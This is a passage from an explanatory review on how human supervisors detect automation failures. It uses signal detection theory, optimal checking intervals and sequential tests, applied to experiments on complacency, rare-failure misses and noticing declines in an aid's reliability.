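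The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a failure's speed from that of its size, because a stronger steering bias is larger from the start and also moves the car off course faster. T combines the two, so the formula describes how detection changes with urgency. It does not show how long drivers would take to detect the same final deviation if it had built up more slowly.

### When a slow failure is safer, and when it is worse

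In the lane experiment, slow failures were safer because a delay did no harm until the car reached an edge that the drivers could see. A slower drift gave them more time to respond than they used.

A limit that people cannot see gives much less protection. The icing pilots had 92 seconds before the stall, and on autopilot 8 of the 20 used all of that time. The limit was the point where the autopilot ran out of control movement, and no instrument showed how close it was. The driving experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* includes a similar distinction, with three silent failures involving hazards the driver can see ahead and three involving hazards the driver cannot see. It counts a takeover only when the driver turns the wheel by more than 10 degrees or presses the brake by more than 10% of its travel, so it could miss a gentle correction to a slow drift.

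A slow failure can do more harm than a fast one if the harm begins at once and adds up. Suppose a pump starts adding too much of a chemical to a tank, the excess flow grows at a steady rate r, and the harm is proportional to the total excess added. If a person notices the problem when the excess flow reaches a fixed threshold θ, the total excess by then is θ²/(2r), so a drift half as fast does twice the harm before it is noticed.

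With θ = 1.5, the excess is 0.75 units at a speed of 1.5 units per second, 3.75 at 0.3 and 11.25 at 0.1. A person who adds up evidence perfectly does better, because they are adding up this excess and so respond at the same total whatever the speed. If the evidence leaks away, as in the earlier example, the excess rises from about 8 units when the drift takes 2 seconds to reach a peak of 3 to about 18 when it takes 30 seconds.

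If the harm from a fault depends only on how long it lasts, only the delay before someone notices it matters. For example, if a machine spoils every part it makes once a fault begins, a supervisor who takes five times as long to notice lets through five times as many bad parts, however gradually the fault began.

The worst case is when a person's sense of normal shifts with the failure. If the drift is slow enough, they never notice the drift itself, and the harm continues until something else reveals it, such as an alarm, an inspection or a stall. A fixed reference prevents this if it is correct. The pilots with a working attitude indicator caught a very slow pitch failure at about 2 degrees, although some took over a minute.

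### Testing size, duration and frequency together

We have found no published experiment that varies peak severity, drift duration and failure frequency independently, although one may exist. Beringer and Harris varied onset speed along with the kind of failure, and Mole and colleagues varied onset speed along with the size of the failure. In both experiments, failures occurred at a fixed and fairly high rate.

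The nearest design is an inspection task in which people looked for scratches on smartphone screens with the help of automation. According to *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection*, which reanalyses the data, Tan and colleagues (2026) had 60 people complete 12 scenarios each. The scenarios crossed the size of a drop in the automation's reliability (0, 5 or 10%) with its initial reliability (75% or 90%) and the type of error it made (false alarms or misses). Tan and colleagues called the size of the drop "failure severity", but it is a change in the base rate, not in peak severity. The duration of the decline was not one of the three factors.

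The effect of one factor may depend on another, so we cannot simply add up results from separate experiments. Suppose a deviation becomes visible at 1.5 and does harm at 3, and people look at the display less often when failures are rare. A fast failure that reaches 3 in 2 seconds is visible for 1 second before it does harm. A slow one that takes 30 seconds is visible for 15. Someone who glances at the display every 20 seconds catches 5% of the fast failures in time and 75% of the slow ones. If they glance once a minute, they catch about 2% of the fast failures and 25% of the slow ones.

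In this example, making failures rarer hardly changes the result for fast failures, which the person was already missing, but it removes most of the advantage of slow ones. An experiment that tested slow failures only when they were frequent would overstate how safe they are for a supervisor who almost never encounters one.

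## What happens to detection when failures are rare?

In many experiments, though not all, people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. This may be because supervisors who seldom encounter failures want more evidence before reporting one, check the system less often, or become worse at telling failures from normal operation. These causes call for different remedies.

Take a supervisor with a d′ of 2 and a criterion at the midpoint, who misses 16% of failures and raises false alarms in 16% of normal episodes. The three changes would affect the results like this:

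| What changes | Misses | False alarms | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| The criterion rises to 1 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The supervisor checks only half of the episodes | 58% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 31% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

In the third row, the supervisor judges the episodes they check exactly as before and reports no failures in the episodes they don't check. Someone with only the counts would conclude that sensitivity had fallen and the criterion had risen, when neither had changed. Response times or eye-movement records can show that a supervisor is checking less, but eye movements can also be misleading. Merritt and colleagues cite two experiments in which complacency persisted even with the automated task in the centre of the screen, so people can apparently look at a display without paying attention to it.

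### The best criterion for a rare failure

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare failures. Let x be the strength of the evidence in one episode, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The curve for failures is then centred on d′/2 and the curve for normal episodes on −d′/2. Dividing the height of the first curve at x by the height of the second shows how much more likely that evidence is if the system has failed:

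likelihood ratio = e^(d′x)

Let p be the base rate. Staying silent is costly if the system has failed, and reporting is costly if it hasn't. The expected cost of silence is the greater of the two when

p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, this means that the observer should report a failure when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

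Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and half of all episodes contain a failure, the optimal β is 1 and the best criterion is the midpoint between the two distributions. At a base rate of 5%, the optimal β is 19. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion is then ln 19 ÷ 2, or about 1.47, standard deviations above the midpoint, and an observer who uses it misses 68% of failures. At a base rate of 1%, an observer with the same d′ who uses the best criterion for that rate misses 90%.

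When failures are rare, the observer who makes the fewest total errors can miss 68% of failures. Among 1,000 episodes at a base rate of 5%, 50 contain a failure. With the criterion at the midpoint, the observer misses 8 of these and raises 151 false alarms, for a total of 159 errors. With the best criterion, the observer misses 34 and raises about 6 false alarms, for a total of 40. Never reporting a failure would produce 50 errors, only about 10 more than the best criterion produces at this sensitivity.

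For most supervisors, a miss and a false alarm are not equally serious. If a miss is 19 times as serious as a false alarm, β returns to 1 at a base rate of 5%, and misses return to 16%. The observer then makes about 193 reports, of which 151 are false alarms and 42, or 22%, are correct. To keep misses at 16% with a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be 99 times as serious as a false alarm, and only about 5% of reports would be correct.

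Rarity matters much less when failures are easy to tell from normal operation. With equal costs, the best observer misses these shares of failures:

| Base rate | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 68% | 30% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 51% | 20% |

Larger deviations are usually easier to see, so a supervisor who adopts a stricter criterion for deciding that the system has failed should mostly miss small failures. If people also miss gross failures when failures are rare, they are probably not checking the system, because a gross failure would meet any sensible criterion.

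### Searching for rare targets

Much of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss rare targets, and in 2013 that newly trained airport screeners do too. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argued that prevalence changes two separate criteria, one for how much an object must look like a target before the searcher reports it and one for how long to search before giving up. On their account, people miss rare targets both because they are more reluctant to report one and because they stop searching sooner.

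The effect also appears when there is only one object to judge. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which students decided whether photographs of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. The students knew what share of the images showed blasts. As that share rose from 25% to 75% in one experiment and from 10% to 90% in the other, misses fell and false alarms rose. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts on average. A change in criterion would produce this pattern, whereas a loss of sensitivity alone would not reduce false alarms when targets are rare.

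Asking several people and taking the majority answer doesn't necessarily reduce misses. If seven people each have an independent 60% chance of missing a target, a majority of them will miss it 71% of the time. In the reanalysis, majority votes reduced misses in most conditions but increased them when blasts made up 10% of the images.

### Trying to correct for rarity

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images were unlabelled, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition. The other third had known answers, which the platform used to give people feedback and rank their performance. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images in half of the conditions and 50% in the other half. Some people answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell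 was a blast.

When blasts made up 20% of the images with feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the share of blasts among the unlabelled images was the same. The change also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, and it lowered the scores of people who leaned towards answering "no". The experiment can't separate these two influences from the effect of the feedback itself.

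Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probability estimates afterwards. They used the images with known answers to work out how to stretch and shift each person's estimates, on a log-odds scale, to match how often the cells were blasts. In the group with 20% blasts in the feedback, this raised individuals' miss rate to about 58% and lowered their false alarm rate to about 3%. They suggest that correcting each person separately can be unstable and can overcorrect when blasts are rare.

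Another explanation, suggested by the best-criterion formula, is that the 50% cutoff was a bigger problem than people's estimates. People missed 38% of blasts and raised false alarms on 12% of other cells, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. At a base rate of 20% and with equal costs, the best observer with that sensitivity would miss about 58% of blasts and raise false alarms on about 5% of other cells, close to what the correction produced. On this reading, people were already more willing to report a blast than the equal-cost rule required. Applying a 50% cutoff to well-calibrated estimates treats misses and false alarms as equally costly. If a miss were four times as costly as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 20%, and the same people would miss about 23% of blasts.

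Correcting the group's estimate worked much better. When the researchers averaged nine people's corrected estimates and then corrected the average as well, the group missed only about 9% of blasts, with false alarms still near 3%. Majority votes on the yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Before this second correction, the average was far too low. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between about 29% and 43% were blasts. Nine people together have much more information than one, but the average of nine cautious estimates is still cautious, and the second correction fixed this. The method requires images with known answers, which many supervisors of automated systems lack.

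### When a computer aid is usually right

People in the blood-cell task judged the images unaided, but people who are given a computer's answer can accept it without looking. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in five online experiments, reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Participants judged whether an image of ten letter-like shapes contained a perfect T among shapes with off-centre crossbars. In all but the first experiment, they also saw the output of a supposed machine-learning model, which drew a box around any T it had found. The researchers had arranged the model's errors in advance, so that sometimes a box surrounded the wrong shape and sometimes a T had no box. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but received no feedback.

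In the second experiment, 208 experienced online workers each saw 120 images, and the model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups. People noticed a wrong box less often when the model was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. When the model was 70–90% accurate, they found only 52–67% of the unmarked Ts, whereas a separate group without a model had found about 74% of all Ts.

The third experiment, with 587 less selected workers, also varied the mix of errors. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the model was wrong:

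| Experiment and model errors | Error on that image | Model 70% right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, equal mix | Wrong box | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| | Unmarked T | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Third, one kind only | Wrong box | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| | Unmarked T | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Third, mostly unmarked Ts | Wrong box | 69% | 71% | 50% |
| | Unmarked T | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Third, mostly wrong boxes | Wrong box | 58% | 73% | 89% |
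| | Unmarked T | 44% | 33% | 44% |

In most rows, the share of errors caught falls from left to right, as expected if people miss a larger share when errors are rare. But the decline in the groups with only one kind of error was not statistically significant. When most errors were wrong boxes, people caught a significantly larger share of them with the most accurate model. The last two experiments, which varied the instructions, also gave mixed results. The estimates are noisy because rare errors provide little data. At 90% accuracy in the equal mix, each person saw only four wrong boxes and four images where the model overlooked a T.

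In the groups where every error was a wrong box, people who accepted the box answered faster than people who rejected it, so they had probably not inspected the shape inside. A minority of participants gave most of these wrong answers. In groups of about 30, 5 participants accepted all or nearly all of the wrong boxes from the 70% accurate model, and 11 did so with the 90% accurate model. The average catch rate was therefore lower with the more accurate model partly because more people had almost stopped checking, while others remained careful. With unmarked Ts, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long, which suggests that people had searched and failed to find the target.

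Matzen and colleagues also compared people by how accurate they thought the model had been. In the group whose model was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The people who overestimated the model may have checked it less because they trusted it too much. They could also have overestimated it because they checked less and so noticed fewer of its errors.

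People can catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors and still end up with fewer wrong answers. When all the model's errors were unmarked Ts, the 70% accurate model made 36 errors and people overlooked about 19. The 90% accurate model made 12 and people overlooked about 8.

### Reliability that stays the same

The best-known experiments on complacency found that consistency mattered more than the number of failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments on the flight task described earlier, in which automation corrects most gauge malfunctions and the person must catch the rest. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of an experiment with the same design and 24 adults.

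Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught either 14 of them (87.5%), leaving 2 for the participant, or 9 (56.25%), leaving 7. Its reliability stayed at one of these levels for some participants and alternated between them every ten minutes for others. All participants also steered and managed fuel by hand, and all knew the automation was imperfect.

People with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the failures, while those with constant reliability continued to catch far fewer. Within the constant group, people who had seven failures to catch in every block did not do significantly better than people who had two. If the groups were equal in size, each constant level had only six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the base rate.

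Parasuraman and colleagues explained the difference with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it and stop questioning that attitude if nothing changes. Changing reliability would keep them questioning it. For the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped working altogether. People used to constant reliability improved but still did not catch up with those used to changing reliability, even though everyone now had to deal with all 16 malfunctions in each block.

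When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, which suggests that people with other tasks missed them because they checked the gauges less often. Two results complicate this explanation. People with alternating reliability did not steer or manage fuel any worse, so there is no sign that they took attention from those tasks. The groups also responded equally fast to the failures they caught, although people who check less often should also notice failures later. The ten-second limit on each malfunction may have hidden such a delay. The experiment has no eye-movement data, so it remains uncertain whether people checked less often.

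### Three displays at once

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) recorded eye movements. Each of their 96 participants supervised several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, whereas they would have looked most at the least reliable one if they had checked each according to how often it failed. The share of failures they detected hardly changed with reliability.

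Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people tend to trust a group of automated displays as a whole. Their result therefore need not contradict a prevalence effect, because a person who treats the displays as one system experiences a single overall base rate and uses the same criterion and checking routine for all of them. To test whether that overall rate matters, an experimenter would have to give different people sets of displays with different overall reliability.

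The type of error made a larger difference. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Matzen and colleagues likewise found unmarked Ts harder to catch than wrong boxes, and Vreuls and colleagues thought that pilots notice a missing control action less easily than an abnormal one. A supervisor can check a false alarm by looking where the alert points, but has to search the whole display to find a miss.

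### Pilots who met many failures or few

In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez report an experiment in which rarity affected sensitivity but not the criterion. Ten pilots each landed a simulated spacecraft 32 times at NASA's Ames Research Center. A thruster or the radar failed on 8 landings (25%) for five of the pilots and on 24 (75%) for the other five. All ten had trained with failures half the time. Pilots scored a hit only if they noticed the failure and identified which of the two it was.

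Pilots who had frequent failures had an average hit rate of about 92% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Pilots who had fewer failures had a false-alarm rate of 19%, and their hit rate is reported as 87.5% in the paper's text but about 80% in its results table. The difference in sensitivity (d′) was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the response criterion did not differ significantly.

Practice could plausibly explain the result, since the pilots in the 75% group met three times as many failures during the test. But with only five pilots in each group, one or two unusually good ones could also explain it. The finding of "no difference in criterion" means less than it seems to, because Marquez and Ramirez calculated the criterion from false alarms alone. Their method measures its distance from the centre of the curve for normal episodes, not from the midpoint between the curves for normal episodes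 and failures.

The failures in this experiment were also in the spacecraft's equipment rather than in the autopilot, which worked perfectly throughout. The pilots had no reason to trust the autopilot less after a radar failure, and they had to look for failures whether or not the autopilot was flying. The results are therefore better evidence about practice in recognising faults than about complacency.

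### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments disagree partly because the base rate can only change people's behaviour if they know it or form an impression of it. The students in the blood-cell experiments knew the exact share of blasts. Matzen and colleagues' participants had to work out the model's accuracy without feedback, and only 68 of the 208 people in the second experiment chose the right figure at the end. Bowden and colleagues (2021) found that the automation reliability people expected affected how well they detected a single failure, but the reliability they had experienced did not. If that holds more widely, studies that change only the experienced failure rate may find little effect, while a remark about reliability in the instructions could have a large one.

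The effect of base rate also depends on the kind of judgement. A blood cell stays on the screen until the person answers, and the difficulty is deciding what it is, so the base rate mainly affects the criterion. A gauge that has left its normal range is obvious to anyone who looks, so detection depends on how often people look, which depends on what else they have to do. Merritt and colleagues concluded from earlier research that reliability may affect detection only when manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention. Even then, the results vary. In one experiment they cite, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, unlike in the comparison of 87.5% and 56.25% reliability.

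None of these base rates is low by the standards of aviation or industry. The lowest is 5%, and most are above 10%. A small effect of base rate between 12.5% and 44% is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the failure rate falls from one in ten to one in ten thousand. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to ordinary supervision by testing people on a single failure.

### Is it complacent to check less?

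Researchers have often inferred complacency from the failures people miss. Merritt and colleagues describe the objection that this is circular, because it defines complacency by the result it is supposed to explain. A person can check as often as they should and still miss a failure, or check far too rarely and catch it by luck. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should.

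That standard can make less checking look sensible. Suppose each check costs g, undetected failures cost h per minute, and failures begin at an average rate of λ per minute and last until someone notices them. With a check every T minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

g/T + λhT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2g/(λh))

If a check costs $1, an undetected failure costs $2 per minute, and failures occur on average once every 100 minutes, the supervisor minimizes the average total cost by checking every 10 minutes. If failures occur once every 10,000 minutes, the best interval is 100 minutes. The average detection delay then rises from 5 to 50 minutes, so an experimenter who measured only the delay would think the supervisor had become complacent, even though any other interval would cost more. But if the rarer failures also cost 100 times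 as much per minute, the best interval would still be 10 minutes.

The best interval can also stay the same for another reason. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and found that it did not depend on the automation's reliability. A simple example can give a similar result. If each malfunction disappears after 10 seconds, as in the gauge task, looking more often than that catches nothing extra, and looking less often saves effort but misses some malfunctions. As long as each malfunction is worth catching, the best routine is to look every 10 seconds, whether the automation leaves two malfunctions or seven for the person to catch.

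People supervising automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it inefficiently by the model's standard. But when the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Complacency may therefore be the wrong explanation for their poor monitoring.

The argument that people can reasonably check less when failures are rare also assumes that they know how often the system fails and how much harm a failure would do. Experience is a poor guide to very low failure rates. A supervisor who has seen 300 correct outputs in a row cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would produce such a run about 5% of the time. The supervisor may also give too little weight to harm to others. A driver who looks at a phone relieves some boredom but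 puts other road users at risk. Without another incentive, such as a reward for checking, looking away can suit the driver and still be negligent.

A reliable system with a poor supervisor can be as safe overall as an unreliable system with a good one. If automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions and the supervisor catches only 30% of the rest, 8.75% get past both. The same share gets through if the automation catches 56.25% and the supervisor catches 80% of the rest. But if the automation stops working altogether and the supervisors go on catching the same shares, the supervisor of the reliable system will miss 70% of all malfunctions, while the other will miss 20%.

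## Can people tell that a system has become less reliable?

A supervisor cannot tell from a single error that a system has become less reliable. In the earlier example, where the error rate of an AI that summarises documents rises from 2% to 6%, even a supervisor who spots and counts every error may need hundreds of outputs to be sure that the rate has changed.

### How many outputs does it take?

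Suppose a system used to be right 90% of the time and may now be right only 85% of the time. If it is now at 85%, errors are 1.5 times as likely as before, so each error is evidence of a decline. Correct outputs are 0.94 times as likely, so each one is weak evidence against a decline. About seven correct outputs cancel the evidence from one error.

Wald's sequential test, the basis of Gai's model, multiplies these ratios together as the outputs arrive. With the same 5% risks of misses and false alarms as before, the observer reports a decline when the product reaches 19 and rules one out when it falls to 1/19. No other test with the same risks needs fewer outputs on average.

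The average is easier to work out with logarithms. If the error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁, each output adds on average

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The test ends near +ln 19 in 95% of cases and near −ln 19 in the other 5%, so the average final total is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. Dividing this by D gives the average number of outputs the test needs. For a fall from 90% to 85%, D is about 0.0122, so the test needs about 217 outputs on average.

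An observer who can see only 100 outputs has to accept higher risks. In the last three columns of the table, this observer reports a decline if the number of errors reaches a set threshold. The thresholds keep the two risks roughly equal.

| Fall in accuracy | Average outputs needed at 5% risks | Errors in 100 that trigger a report | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 217 | 13 | 20% | 25% |
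| 90% to 80% | 60 | 15 | 7% | 8% |
| 75% to 70% | 414 | 28 | 28% | 30% |
| 75% to 65% | 107 | 30 | 15% | 12% |

Halving the size of the fall in accuracy makes the test nearly four times as long. A 5-point fall is also harder to detect from 75% than from 90%. Both falls add five errors per 100 outputs, but the number of errors varies more by chance when errors are common. The standard deviation is about 4.3 errors per 100 outputs at 75% accuracy and 3 at 90%.

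For the AI that summarises documents, the test would need about 99 summaries to detect the rise from 2% to 6%. A reviewer who checks 20 a week would take about five weeks to get through that many.

Real supervisors have a harder task than this ideal observer, who knows both error rates in advance. They have to learn the old rate from experience and don't know the new one. The decline may also be gradual. If accuracy drops from 90% to 80% at once, the next 60 outputs contain six extra errors on average. If it falls evenly over 200 outputs, the first 60 contain about one extra error. Someone who compares this week's outputs with last week's may never see a difference worth reporting, like the person in the earlier model whose sense of normal shifted.

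### Inspecting phone screens with a declining aid

The smartphone inspection task directly tests whether people notice such declines. In each scenario, participants first learned how reliable the aid was over about 60 training trials, with 40 more if they needed them. In the next 100 trials, they checked the aid's individual verdicts and watched for a lasting decline from the training level. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first thought one had occurred. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

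In the original analysis, people reported larger losses of reliability earlier and more accurately. When the aid started at 90% reliability, their reports came later but were more accurate.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed the same data to estimate how large a loss had to be before people reported it. For each scenario, they recorded whether the participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They then fitted curves relating the size of the loss to the probability of a report. Their threshold is the loss, in percentage points, at which that probability reaches 50%:

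| By trial | Threshold from 75% | Threshold from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.16 | 15.67 |
| 40 | 10.14 | 9.65 |
| 60 | 6.44 | 7.12 |
| 80 | 4.14 | 5.62 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.59 |

The difference between the two starting levels was statistically significant only at trials 80 and 100, when a smaller loss of reliability was enough to prompt a report if the aid had started at 75%. This does not necessarily mean that people are better at noticing a decline in an aid that starts out less reliable, because that decline is harder for an ideal observer to detect.

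A loss of 2.52 percentage points adds only two or three errors to 100 trials, which is less than the chance variation in the error count. The sequential test would need about 1,600 outputs to detect a loss of that size. Half of the participants can hardly have detected it within 100 trials, so something else must have made them press the button.

### Reports of a decline that had not happened

The fitted curves also give the probability of a report when the aid had lost nothing. For a typical participant, one whose readiness to report is in the middle of the group, the probabilities by trial 100 are:

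| Loss | From 75% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

If a person has a 31% chance of reporting a decline when none has happened, even a small real decline can raise that chance to 50%. The lower threshold therefore partly reflects readiness to report. The 95% intervals for the two false-alarm rates, 20–45% and 5–15%, do not overlap.

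Treating each scenario as a single yes-or-no judgement separates the two influences. For a 5-point loss, the probabilities give a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of 0 when the aid started at 75%, and a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.6 when it started at 90%. With the more reliable aid, people were better at telling a decline from normal operation, as the ideal observer would be, but they required more evidence before reporting a decline.

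The comparison between the two aids depends on how the threshold accounts for false alarms. If the threshold is the loss at which d′ reaches 1, it is about 5.2 points for the aid that starts at 75% and 3.5 points for the one that starts at 90%, which reverses the order. With the earlier correction for lucky reports, the thresholds are nearly equal, at 4.6 and 4.9 points.

Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability leads people to adopt a stricter criterion and dismiss early errors as chance. This would resemble the criterion that people often adopt when failures are rare. But part of the difference could arise even if people used the same rule for both aids. Someone who reports a decline whenever there are at least five more errors than expected in 100 trials will raise a false alarm 15% of the time at 75% reliability and 7% at 90%, because the number of errors varies more at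 75%.

Participants did almost as well as someone who counted every error perfectly. Under the 100-output rules above, a perfect counter would have a d′ of about 1.1 for the fall from 75% to 70% and 1.5 for the fall from 90% to 85%. If the experimenters fixed the number of errors in each scenario instead of drawing them at random, the totals would vary less than in this calculation and the task would be easier. Nobody fixes the number of errors in real use, so supervisors might do less well there.

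Participants also differed so much in how readily they reported a drop in reliability that a single threshold describes few of them well. When the aid started at 75% reliability and stayed there, a participant one standard deviation more willing to report a drop than the typical participant would raise a false alarm about 75% of the time. A participant one standard deviation less willing would do so about 6% of the time.

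### Thresholds beyond the losses tested

The largest loss tested was 10 points, so both thresholds at trial 20 extrapolate the fitted curves well beyond the data. Those curves give a typical participant only about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point loss by then. This is good evidence that 20 trials were too few for most people to report a loss of that size, but poor evidence that a loss of 16 or 18 points would have been enough. The 40-trial threshold for a drop from 75% is also just outside the tested range.

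The later thresholds also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because the experiment included no losses between 0 and 5 points or between 5 and 10.

The reanalysis also probably reports confidence intervals that are too narrow. It counts each of the 720 scenarios five times, giving 3,600 observations, but the five observations from a scenario are not independent. Anyone who has reported by trial 20 has also reported by trials 40, 60, 80 and 100. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not for this link within a scenario. A survival analysis of the trial on which each person first reported would avoid the problem.

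### Deciding after six observations

People sometimes judge a system's reliability before seeing 100 outputs. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort an object into one of two bins every four seconds. The arm chose the correct bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

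Each student pressed a button when they felt they knew how reliable the robot was. At that moment its reliability rose or fell by 25 or 50 points, or stayed the same. The student pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident of the new level. They then said whether reliability had gone up or down. At each of these steps they could instead answer that nothing had changed.

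The students gave the right answer in 67% of trials with a 50-point change and 48% of trials with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36% of the time and reported a change in the other 64% of trials. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. Reliability changed in six of the nine experimental conditions, so the students had some reason to expect a change, but not enough to justify so many false alarms.

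The students typically became confident after watching five to seven objects. With known rates and 5% risks of error, the sequential test needs only five or six objects to detect a change from 25% to 75%, but about 20 to detect one from 50% to 75%. The students did not watch for reliably longer when the change was smaller. Those who watched longer tended to be right more often, but they may have been more careful in general, so making the others wait might not have helped them as much.

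Furuya and colleagues compared the students with a simple rule, which is to report an improvement if the robot gets at least four of the next six objects right. When the robot's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, this happens 83% of the time, whereas the students correctly reported the change in only 50% of trials. The comparison is too harsh on the students because it ignores the rule's false alarms. A robot that stays at 50% also gets at least four of six right 34% of the time.

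A fairer rule for a robot that starts at 50% would be to report a rise after five or six correct choices out of six, a fall after none or one, and no change otherwise. That rule would be right 53% of the time when reliability changes by 25 points and 78% of the time when it stays the same. The students did nearly as well as the rule when reliability changed, and were right in 50% of trials with a rise and 47% with a fall. But they were right in only 23% of trials in which the robot stayed at 50%, so their main weakness was mistaking chance variation for a change in reliability.

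### Why estimates lag behind

In some experiments, people say how reliable they think a system is instead of reporting a change. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants identified types of ships with help from an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid's reliability switched repeatedly between high and low. In another, it fell by different amounts and then returned to a high level.

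Participants' estimates did not match the aid's true reliability at first. After a period of low reliability, they gave lower estimates even when the aid was performing well again. Tan and colleagues cite this study and a related one as evidence that people learn from experience with a system, but that their estimates often lag behind its true reliability.

A simple learning rule shows how a lag can arise. After each output, the supervisor moves their estimate R by a fraction α of its distance from the latest outcome, which counts as 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

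new R = R + α × (outcome − R)

Suppose the supervisor's estimate is 90% when accuracy falls to 80%. With α = 0.05, the estimate closes 5% of the remaining gap with each output on average, so after 20 outputs it is still about 84%. With α = 0.2, it is close to 80% by then. But at this α, a single error lowers an estimate of 90% to 72%, and chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of 10 points even if accuracy stays at 90%.

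To keep that variation down to 2 points, α has to be about 0.009. The estimate then takes about 78 outputs to reflect half of any fall in reliability. Someone who learns only from recent outcomes cannot have an estimate that is both steady and quick to change, so a lag does not prove that they are learning badly.

The same rule predicts that errors will affect people more than successes do. If the estimate is 90%, an error moves it nine times as far as a correct output does, because the error is more surprising. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise an image, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the aid. Over 40 trials, the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Surprise could explain this result if participants expected the aid to be right most of the time, but so could a tendency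 to judge automation harshly.

Surprise at the aid's errors cannot explain all of the results, though. A failure reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a success increased trust more when the participant had been wrong without the aid. People could therefore trust two systems with the same error rate to different degrees, depending on what the errors led to.

When people's opinion of a system changes, their use of it may not change to match. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted an automated aid's advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than their own judgement. After a period of low reliability, however, their acceptance of its advice diverged from their estimates of its reliability. An experimenter who records only the estimates could misjudge how much people still rely on the system.

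### Errors that the supervisor does not see

These calculations assume that the supervisor sees every error. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates depend on how much experience they have with a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. It measures sensitivity, which here means how well estimates follow differences in reliability rather than d′, and calibration, which is how closely estimates match the true values. Someone who rates a 90% reliable system at 70% and an 80% reliable one at 60% is sensitive but badly calibrated. They could still notice a decline from 90% to 80%, but they would rely on both systems too little.

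Both factors matter even for a supervisor who counts perfectly. The observed accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points after 20 outputs and about 2 points after 200. A supervisor who overlooks half of the errors sees a fall from 90% to 80% as a fall from 95% to 90%, and the sequential test then needs about 128 outputs instead of 60. The automation's misses are often harder to spot than its false alarms, so a decline made up mostly of misses may take longer to notice.

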